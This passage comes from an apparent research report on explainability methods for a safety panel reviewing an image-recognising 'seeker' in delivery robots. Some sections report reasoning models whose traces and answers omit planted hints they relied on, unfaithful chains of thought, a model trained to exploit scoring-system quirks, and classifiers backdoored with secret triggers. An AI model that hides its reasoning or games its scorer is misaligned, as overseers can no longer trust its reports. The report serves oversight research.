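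$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) - \frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for training picture $x_i$, and $D_i$ measures how far that output has moved. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the mean, with $\lambda = 0$, it gives 2, the same as real removal. For networks the two come apart, as the rank correlations with the influence estimates show:

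| Network for reading digits | Retrained from scratch | Training continued without the item | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each experiment removed only 20 items, chosen at random, so the individual figures are rough. Random items also tend to have small effects, whereas Basu and colleagues tested the items with the highest estimated influence, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers. The results for depth also differ, as it had no strong effect in Bae and colleagues' tests.

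Later researchers have largely accepted the reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges its estimates against the PBRF instead of against retraining. The reinterpretation suits a developer looking for mislabelled pictures, but it is less useful to a panel that wants to know whether the robots would stop approaching strangers if the developers removed a batch of synthetic pictures and retrained the seeker. The panel's question is about retraining, where the estimates in the table did little better than chance.

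### Better estimates, at a price

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) has since predicted the effect of removing data much more accurately. It fixes the random start and the order of the data, so that the same data always produces the same network. It then works backwards from the last training step to the first, calculating at each step how much each item's importance affected the final answer. Adding these effects together gives the exact influence, rather than an approximation built from the Hessian.

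They tested the method by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data, retraining, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. For a small image network the rank correlation was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with two billion weights it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

The method calculates the slope exactly, but it only estimates the effect of removing data. If 10 were removed from 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would predict a mean of 2.5, when the true mean is 2. Its predictions accordingly got worse when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20 per cent of the data. The method also requires smooth training, in which small changes in the weight given to the data have steady effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround treats the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point,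 so it doesn't explain the influence of the data used in those steps.

Tracing one of the seeker's decisions takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, so a panel tracing fifty would need the equivalent of 150 to 250 training runs. That is feasible for a small network but not for a large one.

Methods that use less computation need preparation. *Traceprop* (2026) records the necessary gradients while the network trains, which saves one or two further passes through the data, but the buyer would have to ask for this before training began. Other methods approximate the course of training, and according to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), their users cannot yet tell how large the error is in a given run. The error depends partly on routine choices such as the learning rate.

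### The smallest change that flips the answer

A counterfactual example is the smallest change to an input that makes the network give a different answer. In a study for *iFlip* (2026), which generates such examples for text, participants learned the idea from a film review: replacing "boring" with "great" changes the prediction from negative to positive. In symbols, the program looks for

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{such that the answers for } x \text{ and } x' \text{ differ}$$

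For photographs, the smallest change is often faint noise like Hoffmann and colleagues', which explains nothing to a person, so researchers restrict what may change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces regions of the picture with regions from a picture of another class until the classifier's answer changes to that class. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these swaps as well as ordinary examples. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) adds the rule that a region may only replace the same part of the body, so a wing never replaces a head.

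Counterfactuals can show how the seeker combines features, which Shapley values could not. Both imaginary networks gave a face and a coat Shapley values of 0.5 each, although one accepts either feature and the other requires both. If a stranger with neither feature is given the recipient's coat, the first network's answer changes and the second's does not. For the first network, the pictures of the stranger with and without the coat are also the kind of pair that MC/DC requires. A reviewer need not trust the tool that found the pair, because she can run the seeker on both pictures herself.

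She will find it harder to confirm that the change is the smallest. If a search finds no small change that makes the seeker accept a stranger, it may have missed one. The result also applies only to one stranger in one picture, and it depends on which changes the analyst allows. For example, a program that can swap only faces cannot test the effect of changing the coat.

People can misread the pairs as well. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants saw rows of pictures that changed gradually from one class to another. The background sometimes changed along with the features that mattered. Of 21 participants who mentioned this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Evidence of this kind is scarce. Most user tests have used tables of data, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) counts only a handful that used images.

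### A trace to data, not to a requirement

Suppose the seeker approaches a bystander during a trial, and the developers use an influence ranking to find a batch of training pictures in which a stranger is labelled as the recipient. They now have a specific fault to correct. Of the five things that readable code gives a reviewer, this comes closest to traceability. The reviewer can trace a wrong answer to something in the development record that probably contributed to it, which she cannot do with a saliency map.

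With code, though, the reviewer can continue the trace to a requirement. A training picture has only the label "recipient", with no reason for it. If the seeker is required to identify the recipient by his side profile, a list of influential pictures cannot show whether it does, because every one of them may show both his profile and his coat. The reviewer also cannot find an unwanted function by searching the training set, because no picture in it corresponds to one.

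A fault that runs through the whole data set is particularly hard to trace. If thousands of synthetic pictures share the same simulator quirk, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low influence score. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores groups of items by how much more uncertain the model would become without them. The method favours varied groups over near-copies, but someone would still have to recognise what the pictures had in common.

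None of these methods covers whole classes of input, and their repeatability varies. Nearest neighbours stay the same if the weights, layer and training set do. Influence rankings depend on damping and on how the program approximates the Hessian. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) calculates that small changes to the new picture can also alter the influence scores, especially when pictures have many pixels. Suppliers may have reasons to alter the scores too. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) examines participants in a shared training project who manipulate their scores while keeping their contributions useful. It says researchers have rarely considered this threat.

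The panel also needs the training data for most of these methods. With the weights alone, it could search for counterfactuals but could not look up neighbours, see the pictures behind the prototypes or calculate influence. Before the supplier starts work, a programme that intends to offer such evidence would have to secure the right to keep the exact version of the data that trained the fielded network and to hand it over.

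## Extracted rules, concepts and readings of a network's internals

A list of if-then rules looks far more like source code than a saliency map or a row of training pictures does. If the robots' developers could give the safety panel such a list for the seeker, the reviewers could trace each rule to a requirement and search for unintended functions. Researchers have tried to produce one by fitting rules to the network's answers and by looking for concepts and steps in its internal calculations. Language models can also write out reasons for their own answers.

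### Rules fitted to a network's answers

To extract rules, an analyst runs the network on many inputs and trains a surrogate model to reproduce its answers, whether or not those answers are correct. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which asks one yes-or-no question after another, so every path through it reads as an if-then rule. The analyst then measures the agreement, or fidelity, on inputs that she kept out of the fitting. For a network $h$ and a surrogate $g$, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it as the share of $n$ inputs on which both give the same answer:

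$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=h(x_i)\big]$$

Extracted rules often agree closely with the network, but seldom completely. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) fitted decision trees to networks that classified medical records. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agreement was 0.997 for skin diseases, 0.956 for breast cancer and 0.842 for prostate cancer, where the dataset had only 97 records. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) trained networks to stay close to small trees, yet the trees matched them on only 89 per cent of cases on average.

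Suppose a tree agreed with the seeker on 98 per cent of 10,000 test pictures. On the other 200, the robot does not follow the rule the panel reads. The content of those pictures matters more than their number. If the test set included 250 pictures of bystanders who looked much like the recipient, all 200 disagreements could fall among them, and the tree would misstate the network's answer for four fifths of that group. The panel might then read that the robot refuses such people the package when it actually hands it to them. Disagreements may well cluster like this, because a small tree has room only for the common cases. The 2019 method allows its networks to depart from the tree on difficult examples.

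The panel should ask the developers to list the 200 pictures, which they can do by running both models. The list can't include disagreements on pictures that don't exist yet. Even if the tree and the network agreed on all 10,000, the panel could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 pictures of the same kind, which may not include pictures from a rainy street in another city.

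*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a way to convert a tree ensemble, which combines the answers of many decision trees, into a single tree that gives the same answer for every input. But an exact tree for the seeker's network might need a separate branch for each of the network's on/off patterns, which would make it too large for anyone to read.

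Even if an extracted rule always gives the same answers as the network, the network may reach them differently. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity (giving the same answers) from internal fidelity (reaching them in the same way). For example, if the recipient wears the same coat in every test picture, the rule "deliver if the face matches" could agree every time with a network that uses only the coat.

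In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives a real example. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in such data, so a program that used only those two factors could have produced similar scores.

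A surrogate can also match a network closely while missing what made the network more accurate than simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this in surrogates for networks that predict quantities, and several of the surrogates did worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the fidelity of surrogates for a single case, such as LIME's, fell sharply as the networks gained layers. It fell fastest for LIME's usual linear sums.

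Images pose a more basic obstacle to rule extraction, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A decision tree fitted to the seeker's inputs would test conditions such as "pixel 4,112 is brighter than 0.6", and the result can change if the man takes half a step to the left. The developers need inputs that mean something before they can write rules that a reviewer can compare with a requirement.

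### Concepts and what leaks past them

A concept activation vector is an attempt to find such a meaning inside a finished network. The analyst collects some pictures that show a concept, such as a beard, and some that don't. She records the numbers $h$ that each picture produces at one layer and finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The vector $v$ points straight across that boundary, towards the beards. TCAV, one of the methods in Adebayo and colleagues' hidden-cue study, then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score $S$ for "recipient":

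$$\nabla_h S \cdot v > 0$$

The TCAV score is the share of recipient pictures for which this holds, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9. It counts the direction of the effect but not its size, so a decisive influence and a trivial one can get the same score. The vector also depends on the analyst's examples. If most of the bearded men in those examples wear coats, the "beard" vector will partly represent coats.

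Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the network instead. In the description that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives, a concept encoder $g$ turns the picture into values for a set of named concepts, and a classifier head $f$ works out the answer from those values:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The seeker's concepts might be a beard, a hooked nose and a receding chin. The head could then be a short rule that the panel could trace to the requirement to identify the recipient by his side profile. No other technique so far gets this close to readable code for an image network. But the encoder is still a file of weights, so the review would be like reviewing a program that calls a function named "has_beard" without being able to read that function.

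It could test the function against labelled pictures, but a function that passes can still carry more information than its name suggests. Concept values are usually fractions. Suppose the encoder gives 0.99 to a bearded man in the recipient's coat and 0.91 to a bearded man in any other coat. Both values correctly indicate a beard, but the head can also use a threshold of 0.95 to distinguish the coats. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes values that carry information about other concepts from values that carry extra information about the answer, and adds that some designs let information bypass the concepts.

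One sign of leakage is a model that does better than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures the surplus:

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_f - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\ 0)$$

Here $\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. Suppose other men share the recipient's beard, nose and chin, so those features can identify him correctly at most 80 per cent of the time. If the model is right 92 per cent of the time, the extra 12 percentage points come from information other than the named features. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) builds on another test, which keeps only the concepts that should be irrelevant and checks whether the model can still predict the answer.

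*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a leakage score, which is zero when a predicted concept carries no more information about the answer than the concept's true value does. The plain bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored about twice that. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A panel that chose by leakage score alone would therefore pick the design whose stated concepts have the least to do with its decisions.

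The obvious remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before it reaches the head, as the "hard" models in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. In the example, 0.99 and 0.91 both become "yes", so the information about the coat is lost. The encoder could still report a beard on a clean-shaven man in the right coat, but testers can find that error. Rounding reduces accuracy, because no head can distinguish two people with the same list of yeses and noes.

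### Reasons in words

The seeker produces only scores. A developer could train a second model to write captions such as "identified by jawline and beard", but these would be post-hoc explanations with the same weakness as the others. Language models differ because the text they write is part of how they work. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and each word it has written feeds into the calculation of the next. If such a model took over the robots' mission planning, its developers could offer the panel these traces as a running commentary.

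Researchers test the traces by planting a cue, as others did with saliency maps. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, first plainly and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had another language model judge whether the trace acknowledged relying on it. This happened in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases. The rate depended heavily on the hint:

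| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 |

The acknowledgement rate also varied by model, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and size explained little of the difference. The judging method mattered too, as a second procedure that looked for keywords first put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. An earlier study had found only 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Because DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly doubled between the two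 studies, a panel couldn't treat either figure as a property of the model. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

Traces mention the hint far more often than final answers do. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5 per cent of traces and about 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to users. One model mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8 per cent of cases neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint. A programme that buys a reasoning model would therefore have to secure access to the full traces.

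An average of 70 per cent is more useful to a safety panel than it sounds, because a panel looks for habits, which influence many answers. If each affected trace independently had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, five traces would all omit it only about once in 400 times. But omissions are probably not independent. The rate was also only 13.9 per cent for the model that least often mentioned the hint about its earlier answer, and at that rate five traces would all omit the hint nearly half the time. Reviewers would also have to include the cue in their tests without knowing what it was, and then notice it in traces whose typical length ranged from about 800 to 3,800 tokens (words or parts of words).

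Models also give unfaithful reasoning when researchers plant nothing to cause it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 instruction-tuned and reasoning models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. One model usually answered no to both. For the first question it reasoned correctly about hemispheres, and for the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 4,834 pairs, the share with such a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions may arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, though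 they found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

The 0.04 per cent and the 25 per cent for the same model are compatible because they measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often ordinary questions exposed a contradiction, while the earlier study counted how often the trace mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. The earlier study's measure is closer to what a panel needs, because the panel has to judge what a trace leaves out.

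Reviewers can test whether a reasoning trace affects the model's answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer stops changing halfway through the trace, the model probably wrote the rest after its answer was settled. A trace that fails this test is not the program the model is running, though passing doesn't show that a trace is complete.

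### Tracing the calculation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps a network performs from its internal numbers. Of the methods covered here, it is the closest in spirit to code inspection. A single unit usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are combinations of units that respond to one recognisable thing. Some have traced circuits of such features in image networks, but the most ambitious recent work concerns language models.

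In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a readable stand-in for part of a model. They trained a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of the model's ordinary layers, with a penalty that keeps all but a few features at zero for any given word. They then calculated how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the next word, and drew the result as a graph. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with 30 million features.

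When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a weaker path directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". They checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence about the mechanism that no saliency map provides, because it identifies an intermediate step and lets researchers predict what will happen if they change it.

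They also studied a version of the model that had been separately trained to cater to known quirks of an automatic scoring system. One habit it learned was to add a rhyme about the task after a requested poem. Suppressing the features for these quirks cut the probability of that rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers found an unwanted function and partly switched it off, as a safety panel would want to do, but they knew about the quirks beforehand.

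Both papers acknowledge large gaps. The stand-in matches a small test model's next word only about half the time, on a set that leaves out the words the model found easy. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms, which make the stand-in's numbers match the model's but have no interpretation. The graphs show what information moves from one word to another but not why it moves. Each graph covers one prompt, and pruning it removes about nine tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured a small fraction of the mechanism.

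They also concluded that, in a safety case, the method's failure to find a problem would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing the model is safe, given the likelihood of missing something important. A reviewer who has read every line of the interlock and found no second way to release the weapon has much stronger evidence of safety.

The features themselves are open to doubt. Much of this research uses sparse autoencoders, which also break a layer's numbers down into a few active features at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Accounting for most of the variation is therefore weak evidence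 that the features are the ones the network uses.

Practical tests have also been discouraging. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to the layer's numbers, did better, and the team made fundamental research on the autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested them on finding spurious cues, a task that matters more to a weapon reviewer. They seemed promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results. A panel should therefore give little weight to a list of features that isn't supported by interventions in the original model. The Dallas experiment relied on such interventions, so these results don't refute it.

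Some researchers now train networks to be easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to zero, and the circuits for a set of simple tasks came out roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model relied on it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. So far this work covers simple behaviours in language models, but it would let a reviewer read the network that runs rather than rules extracted from it.

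### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes with explanations added. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in places that its reader can't identify.

Her main example is a rule list that a learning program called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The complete list predicts an arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input.

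A reviewer could inspect this list as code and conclude that it will never predict an arrest for anyone over 23 with three or fewer earlier offences. She could also see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores that too, according to Rudin, and many judges may not know it. Every condition in the list has a meaning, so MC/DC would be a meaningful test. Reviewers can misread even short rules, but a colleague can check their reading against the text.

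CORELS finds the list by minimising errors and length together:

$$\min_{f}\ \left(\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a further rule is added only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the training cases. A weapon programme would have to choose this setting carefully, because a dangerous situation that makes up half a per cent of the data could never justify its own rule, however many people it might kill. A reviewer could see that the rule was missing, though, and the developer could add it by hand.

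Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and criticises a chart in DARPA's call for its Explainable AI programme that showed such a trade-off without data. Her evidence is good for a certain kind of problem. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, and being able to read the models helped the team correct the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked for an explained black box, readable models did just as well. She also suggests, as a theory still to be confirmed, that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

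All of these problems start from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of earlier offences. Re-arrest also depends on many things that no record contains, so a complicated model has little room to do better than a simple one. Recognising a man from the side is different because the picture contains the answer, and the difficulty is getting from pixels to named concepts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image recognition much more accurate, that no clear definition of a readable image model exists, and that a short rule about pixels would make no sense.

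For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network, which she helped design, but it can match two faces for reasons no one would recognise. She was also confident that an explanation would have exposed a neural network's reliance on the word "portable" printed on hospital X-rays. A later experiment with hospital tags by Adebayo and colleagues suggests otherwise, because the saliency maps highlighted the tag even for networks that ignored it.

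The delivery robots contain both kinds of problem. The mission planner's classifier has 17 named inputs, so Rudin's argument applies fully. If the developers wanted to replace it with a neural network, the panel could reasonably ask why. She proposes requiring anyone who sells a black box to report the accuracy of the readable alternatives, and a programme could put that requirement in a contract. For the seeker, the best readable alternative would probably be a hard concept bottleneck followed by a short rule. The panel could then see how much accuracy the robots would lose by using a final step that the panel could read. A less accurate seeker might approach the wrong person more often.

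## What people conclude from explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps a safety panel only if its members draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested this by showing people explanations and counting how often they predicted a model's answers, caught its mistakes or rejected a faulty model. No published study seems to have tested weapon safety reviewers, certifiers or military evaluators. The participants have mostly been members of the public, students and data scientists, and their tasks ranged from checking house prices to finding faults in a computer player's plans.

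### DARPA's user studies

About 12,700 people took part in user studies for DARPA's Explainable AI programme. Turek, then the programme's manager, summarised the results in a 2021 set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of the participants, in person or by video call, and the rest did the experiments alone. DARPA had planned to test every team's work on one of two shared problems but then let the teams explore a wider range, which makes their results hard to compare.

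People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't. That is weak evidence for a safety panel, since people can like an explanation that is wrong. Explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the system was wrong and were especially useful in unusual cases. This would be encouraging, since those are the cases a reviewer is looking for, but the slides give no figures for it and other experiments have found the opposite.

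In one project, radiologists saw chest images together with examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at detecting the condition themselves. A reviewer of the delivery robots' seeker has to make similar predictions. However, Turek does not report how well the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers without the examples, so the examples may not have helped.

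Turek's timeline for developing an AI system includes validation, acceptance testing and regulatory review. He lists regulators among the people who need explanations, but none of his main findings from the user studies concerns them. The closest the slides come to certification is a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for finding poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a picture contains a secret trigger. The tool generates altered pictures that give clues to what the trigger might be. The user then adds the suspected trigger to other pictures to see whether the classifier's answers change. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than automated systems alone.

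Hidden triggers are among the unintended functions that code inspection looks for. The tool's users had an advantage over a safety panel because they knew what kind of fault to look for. They also did not have to trust the explanation, because they used it to decide what to test and then checked it by running the classifier.

### Quality testers and data scientists

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave people a task much closer to a reviewer's. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells networks for recognising animals. Each participant saw photographs of dogs, the breed that the network had given for each one, and a saliency map, and then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, on the same scale from 1 to 5 as in the hidden-cue study. Some of the networks were sound and others had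 a defect that the researchers had put there. These are the median ratings for three of the conditions:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a network whose top layer the researchers had scrambled, and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. Their stated reasons for rejecting these networks, and the one trained with wrong labels, had little to do with the maps. They mainly relied on seeing that the networks were naming the wrong breeds. In a separate experiment, maps for a mislabelled training picture had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 to the maps from a network trained with the correct label, so the maps would have given participants little help with wrong labels.

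Only the network that relied on the background resembles a seeker with a hidden fault. Most participants noticed the right clue, saying that its maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the network. A seeker that recognises the recipient by his coat will identify him correctly in every test picture in which he wears it. The panel would then see no wrong answers and would have to reject the seeker on the maps alone, which these participants hesitated to do.

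Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar, and might behave differently in an unfamiliar field. Because every participant saw maps, the study also could not measure what the maps added. Their 2022 study of hidden cues included a group without explanations and found that the maps had a modest effect. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people had to predict an image network's answers on new pictures. Saliency maps improved their understanding of the network but were of limited use for making the predictions.

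Professional experience with machine learning doesn't seem to solve the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two tools to look for common problems in models, and surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other builds generalised additive models, which people can read because they add up a separate effect for each input. According to Jude's (2020) course summary of the paper, the main result was that participants tended to trust the tools too much. Since one of the tools produces readable models, the finding is a warning for panels that follow Rudin's advice as well as for those that accept saliency maps.

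### Transparent models and missed mistakes

The most direct test of readable models was *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The experiments used a simple model that predicts house prices from a weighted sum of a home's features. Some participants could see how the model worked, and others saw it as a black box. The researchers also varied the number of features. All versions made the same predictions, so any difference in the results had to come from what participants saw.

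In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its answers, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see the model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think these people had too much information to take in.

A weapon reviewer has weeks, rather than the minutes the experiment's participants had, and can check a weighted sum with a calculator. But the experiment does separate predicting what a model will do from noticing when it is wrong. A reviewer who can work out what the robots' mission planner will do in a given situation may still fail to notice that it is the wrong thing to do. To guard against this, a panel could have reviewers write down the correct answer for each test case before they see the model's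 answer or its workings.

With images, people find it hard even to tell from an explanation whether the answer is right. *HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. The four kinds were Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, a decision tree built from prototypes, and BagNet, a network that classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches. The explanations increased people's trust even when the network was wrong. Explanations for right and wrong answers also looked too similar for people to tell the two apart.

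*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE asked participants to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which people do unreliably. It also points out that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, which prototype networks use to reach an answer. A reviewer with the complete calculation might therefore do better than HIVE's participants did with prototypes. This second objection is weaker for Grad-CAM, which has no prototypes to sort.

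Explanations can raise people's confidence while making their decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study in which participants matched research papers to suitable reviewers. Those who saw passages highlighted by common explanation methods were more confident, but their decisions were worse by a statistically significant margin. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, nearest-neighbour explanations also made participants less accurate with dog breeds.

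### A small average gain

Single experiments can mislead, so Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 of them from 27 articles. In each, people had to choose the right category for something, often with an AI's advice. Haag expressed the benefit of explanations as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread $s$ of individual scores:

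$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{with explanations}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison group}}}{s}$$

In studies with about 4,600 participants, people who had an AI's answer and an explanation scored 0.52 higher on this scale than people who had no help. Most of that benefit came from the answer. In studies with about 7,700 participants, people who had both scored 0.09 higher than people who had only the answer. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would score higher than about 54 per cent of people who had only the answer, compared with 50 per cent if the explanation had no benefit.

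Even this estimate of the gain may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the greatest risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation, and 0.05 in the most careful ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. No kind of explanation was clearly better than the others. The estimates were 0.11 for saliency maps and other feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

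These studies are about using a model's advice, not inspecting the model. Haag left out experiments in which people had to predict what a model would do, which are closer to a reviewer's work, to keep the studies comparable. The average also treats all correct decisions as equally valuable, and this can hide a change that would worry a safety panel. Suppose a network gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and people have to accept or reject each one:

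| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 68 | 74 |

In this invented example, explanations make people more accurate overall because they accept more answers, and most answers are right. But people now catch only two of the 20 mistakes instead of eight. Researchers call this over-reliance, and it would count as an improvement in an experiment that scores only total accuracy. For a weapon, each of the six additional missed mistakes could be a bystander holding a package.

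### How a misleading explanation does harm

An explanation with no real information in it would be harmless if readers gave it no weight. The harm comes from giving it more weight than it deserves. Suppose that 70 per cent of seekers like the robots' are sound and 30 per cent rely on the coat. Suppose also that the saliency map highlights the face for 90 per cent of the sound ones and for 80 per cent of the faulty ones. A reviewer who sees a map of the face should then put the probability that this seeker is sound at

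$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.72$$

She has learned almost nothing from the map, since she would have said 0.70 without it. But if she assumes that only 10 per cent of faulty seekers would produce such a map, the same calculation gives 0.95. At 0.70 she would probably insist on testing the seeker with the coat on other people. At 0.95 she might decide that the test isn't worth the delay. If so, the panel is worse off than it would have been without the map, because it skipped a test that would have found the fault.

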